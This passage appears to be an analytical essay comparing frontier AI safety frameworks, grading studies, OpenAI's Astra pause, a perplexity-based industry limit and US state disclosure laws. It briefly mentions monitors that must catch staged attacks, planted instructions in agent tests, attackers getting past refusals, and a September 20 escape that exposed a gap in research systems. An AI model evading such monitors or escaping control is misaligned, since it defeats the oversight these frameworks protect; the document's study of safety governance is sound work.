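Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on argument. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* examines version 3.2, from April 2026, which has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. Under the policy, a developer should make "a compelling argument" that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not specify which test results would show that a model has crossed either threshold.

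The same month, Anthropic had to interpret the threshold for new weapons. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company acknowledged that the wording, taken at face value, already applied to many models, because they give "significant help" to people developing such weapons. Anthropic rejected this reading because it did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's interpretation may well be sensible, but the company chose it when it already had a model to which the rule might apply.

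Google's framework of September 2025 sets critical capability levels. Its threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out, OpenAI could rate a model High even if it fell below Google's threshold. Stelling and colleagues credit Google with matching capability levels to security levels and explaining the match, but Google only recommends those security levels.

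The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to set their own limits on acceptable risk, justify them and send their framework to the EU's AI Office. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge each risk, and the risks taken together, to be acceptable.

| Framework | Decision rule | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High level | High → (security ∧ sufficient safeguards) before release | Whether the model is High, and what is sufficient |
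| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical level | Critical → (security ∧ sufficient safeguards) during development | The same, plus the standard itself, which version 2 leaves open |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | release → every remaining risk is acceptable | What is acceptable |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | threshold crossed → a compelling argument that the risk is contained | What counts as crossing, and what is compelling |
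| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | critical level reached → (matching security ∧ adequate safety case) | How much harm the model adds, and what is adequate |
| EU code of practice | go ahead → (each risk acceptable ∧ total risk acceptable) | What is acceptable |

### Two models with similar abilities and different rules

The two April 2026 releases mentioned at the start show how much depends on having a threshold at all. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps:

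| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Release | April 23 | April 7 |
| Average steps completed | 22 | 22 |
| Complete attacks | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Company's cyber threshold | High | None |
| What the company's rule triggered | New safeguards and restricted access | Nothing |
| Under the paper's proposed rule | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

The two models had comparable abilities. If both had a true success rate of 40%, their results over ten attempts each would differ by at least four successes about 11% of the time, so the test does not firmly establish that Mythos Preview was better. But both models completed the attack at least once, which is enough to trigger the paper's proposed rule, and by the paper's assessment Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking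 challenges.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned cyberattacks but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, two months before the release.

Anthropic still took precautions. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, it worked with leading security companies to fix thousands of previously unknown flaws that the model had found. This may have protected the public better than routine safeguards would have, but nobody could have predicted this response from the policy.

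Restricting a model is not always safer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a case where skilled attackers can steal, copy or buy an equivalent model faster than ordinary defenders can. In its baseline, attackers need about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so withholding the model gives attackers a head start.

Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If those defenders need three months on average, then under the model's assumptions a three-month head start is long enough 57% of the time, and a six-month one 74%. Commey does not conclude that companies should release everything, since open release also helps amateurs and nobody can recall a downloaded model. But a threshold that triggers "restricted access" should specify who gets access and for how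 long.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule to a model that might have crossed the line:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 6 | Concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| August 7 | Announced this, paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent |
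| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| September | Released GPT-6 Astra, planning to give its advanced cyber abilities to selected testers first |

OpenAI announced its response in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after the finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later described great costs and delays to its research.

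It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule. The framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. Perhaps it regarded those requirements as the standard. The August 7 announcement lists kinds of protection, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but does not specify how well each must work.

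OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. As of August 18, it had not yet done so. The company therefore had to work out much of what the rule requires at that level when a model might already have reached it.

The threshold was only partly responsible for the slowdown. OpenAI attributed its August measures to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, and outsiders cannot tell how long the pause would have lasted without the break-in. The escape of September 20 then showed that the strengthened research systems still had a gap. The written threshold prompted OpenAI to act early, but did not by itself establish that the protections were good enough.

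### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI checked 12 frameworks for rules that pair a measurable threshold for danger with one for protection. They call the measure of danger a key risk indicator and the measure of protection a key control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. For the coding agent, such a rule might require the monitor to catch at least 99% of staged attacks if the agent completes the simulated network attack even once in ten attempts. The laboratory would also have to explain why 99% is enough.

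The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Vague wording such as "we may consider" earned lower marks than a firm commitment. One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked all the results for consistency. These are some of the scores:

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
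|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score from any company on each criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The paired indicators belong to risk analysis, the group with the lowest top score. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical limits on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None scored above 50% for showing that its paired indicators would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. But 10 of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing who decides on a release and how.

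The last row of the table is encouraging, because a company could score three times the median just by copying its competitors' best provisions. But the overall score is an average, so strong governance can make up for missing thresholds, which is the fault discussed at the start. Anthropic comes first overall, but if each company is judged by its weakest group, OpenAI leads with 28% to Anthropic's 21%.

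The scores also have limits as evidence. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment, but a company can set a clear threshold far too high or ignore its commitments. The researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had promised in its framework. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework.

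METR has counted which elements the 12 policies share, without grading them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the totals:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| How often to run evaluations | 9 of 12 |
| Ways of holding the company to account | 12 of 12 |

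Many companies' policies mention halting development without binding the company to do so, so counting such policies can leave a very different impression from grading them. METR found conditions for halting development in two-thirds of the policies. Stelling and colleagues graded companies on how clearly they commit to stopping when safeguards fall short, and gave two-thirds of them 25% or less and none more than 50%.

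### A shared limit for the whole industry

If each company chooses its own thresholds, a cautious one may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common limits, first in a November 22, 2026 essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. He wants developers to agree on a level of capability that none will exceed until they can monitor and understand models better.

Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers usually report its logarithm:

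log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower value means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on its own internal code. The percentages below convert them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

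| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further major advances, by OpenAI's forecast |

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on the essay in the company's proposal on human control. As People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains, they want adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on monitorability:

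log-perplexity below the agreed limit → developers can reliably monitor the model

This if-then rule has an advantage over most existing frameworks because its condition is a number that a company can calculate before any debate about what the model might do. Monitorability is also a reasonable first requirement, because developers who can't follow what a model is doing will struggle to check their other safeguards.

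But the rule is still incomplete. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The essay's example of the milestone is a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning, but a company would need to know how many violations that successor must catch.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could stay at the perplexity limit while building stronger models. Adding other tests would help if crossing the limit on any one of them triggered the requirement. If companies could average the results, a good perplexity figure could offset a test result showing a dangerous ability.

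Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out, they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Measuring prediction per character would largely remove the token problem. To address the differences in training data, an independent body could keep a secret set of texts and test every company's models on it. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot currently verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. No comparable figures from other laboratories are available, so nobody can tell which company a given limit would stop first.

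The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The nearest existing agreement is the White House Accord, which leaders of six technology companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

A voluntary limit could still help companies that would like to slow down but fear doing so alone. OpenAI says it paused training in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But one company that refuses to join can weaken the agreement, and developers of freely downloadable models may have little reason to accept it.

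### What US states require companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days but don't have to publish those reports.

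New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

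California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law sets no minimum threshold that every company must meet, which gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises to catch 95% of violations has plainly broken its promise if it catches 90%, but it would be much harder to fine if it had promised only "appropriate monitoring."

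Publishing frameworks is still useful because journalists, customers and researchers can compare them and notice when a company weakens one. But lawmakers who want firm commitments would have to require numbers or set a minimum themselves. Otherwise, the law may reward the companies that commit to the least.

### A checklist for an outside reader

A reader who wants to know how much a company's gate is worth can start with five questions:

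| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Are the conditions numerical? | "The monitor must catch at least 95% of staged violations" | "Appropriate monitoring" |
| Did the company fix them beforehand? | A published limit that predates the tests | A limit that first appears beside the result |
| Did it test the version it shipped? | Results for the exact model, instructions and tools | Results for an earlier version |
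| Did anyone independent check? | Outsiders chose some of the tests and published the results | Outsiders saw only what the company selected |
| Is an override costly? | Named people publish their reasons and answer to the board | An executive can accept the risk in private |

The answers should not be added up into a single score. A precise limit is of little use if the company chose it after seeing the result, and an independent check does not make up for testing the wrong version of the model.

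Under its framework, OpenAI tests dangerous abilities on a variant of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but tests of the safeguards should use the version that customers will get. A reader should also check which updates count as new models. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model it adapts from one below the High level, unless it has reason to think the model's abilities have grown significantly.

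The independence of outside assessors depends more on the terms they work under than on how many there are. OpenAI's four embedded assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect independence better than the frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded, none of which promised not to interfere with outside findings. However, they still give OpenAI some control over what readers learn.

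People are less likely to use an override if they stand to lose something by it. A fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company that expected a month's delay to cost it $100 million. Having to publish an explanation under the chief executive's name might deter it more, especially since the executive could be blamed if a failure followed.

The invented laboratory does well on four of the five questions. It has numerical limits, a dated test plan, a digital fingerprint of the version it tested, and overrides that require two signatures and a written reason. It should also publish those reasons. But nobody outside the laboratory has checked anything. The laboratory could ask an independent group to write some of the planted instructions and stage some of the violations without showing them to the engineers, and agree in advance that the group may publish the results even if the agent fails.
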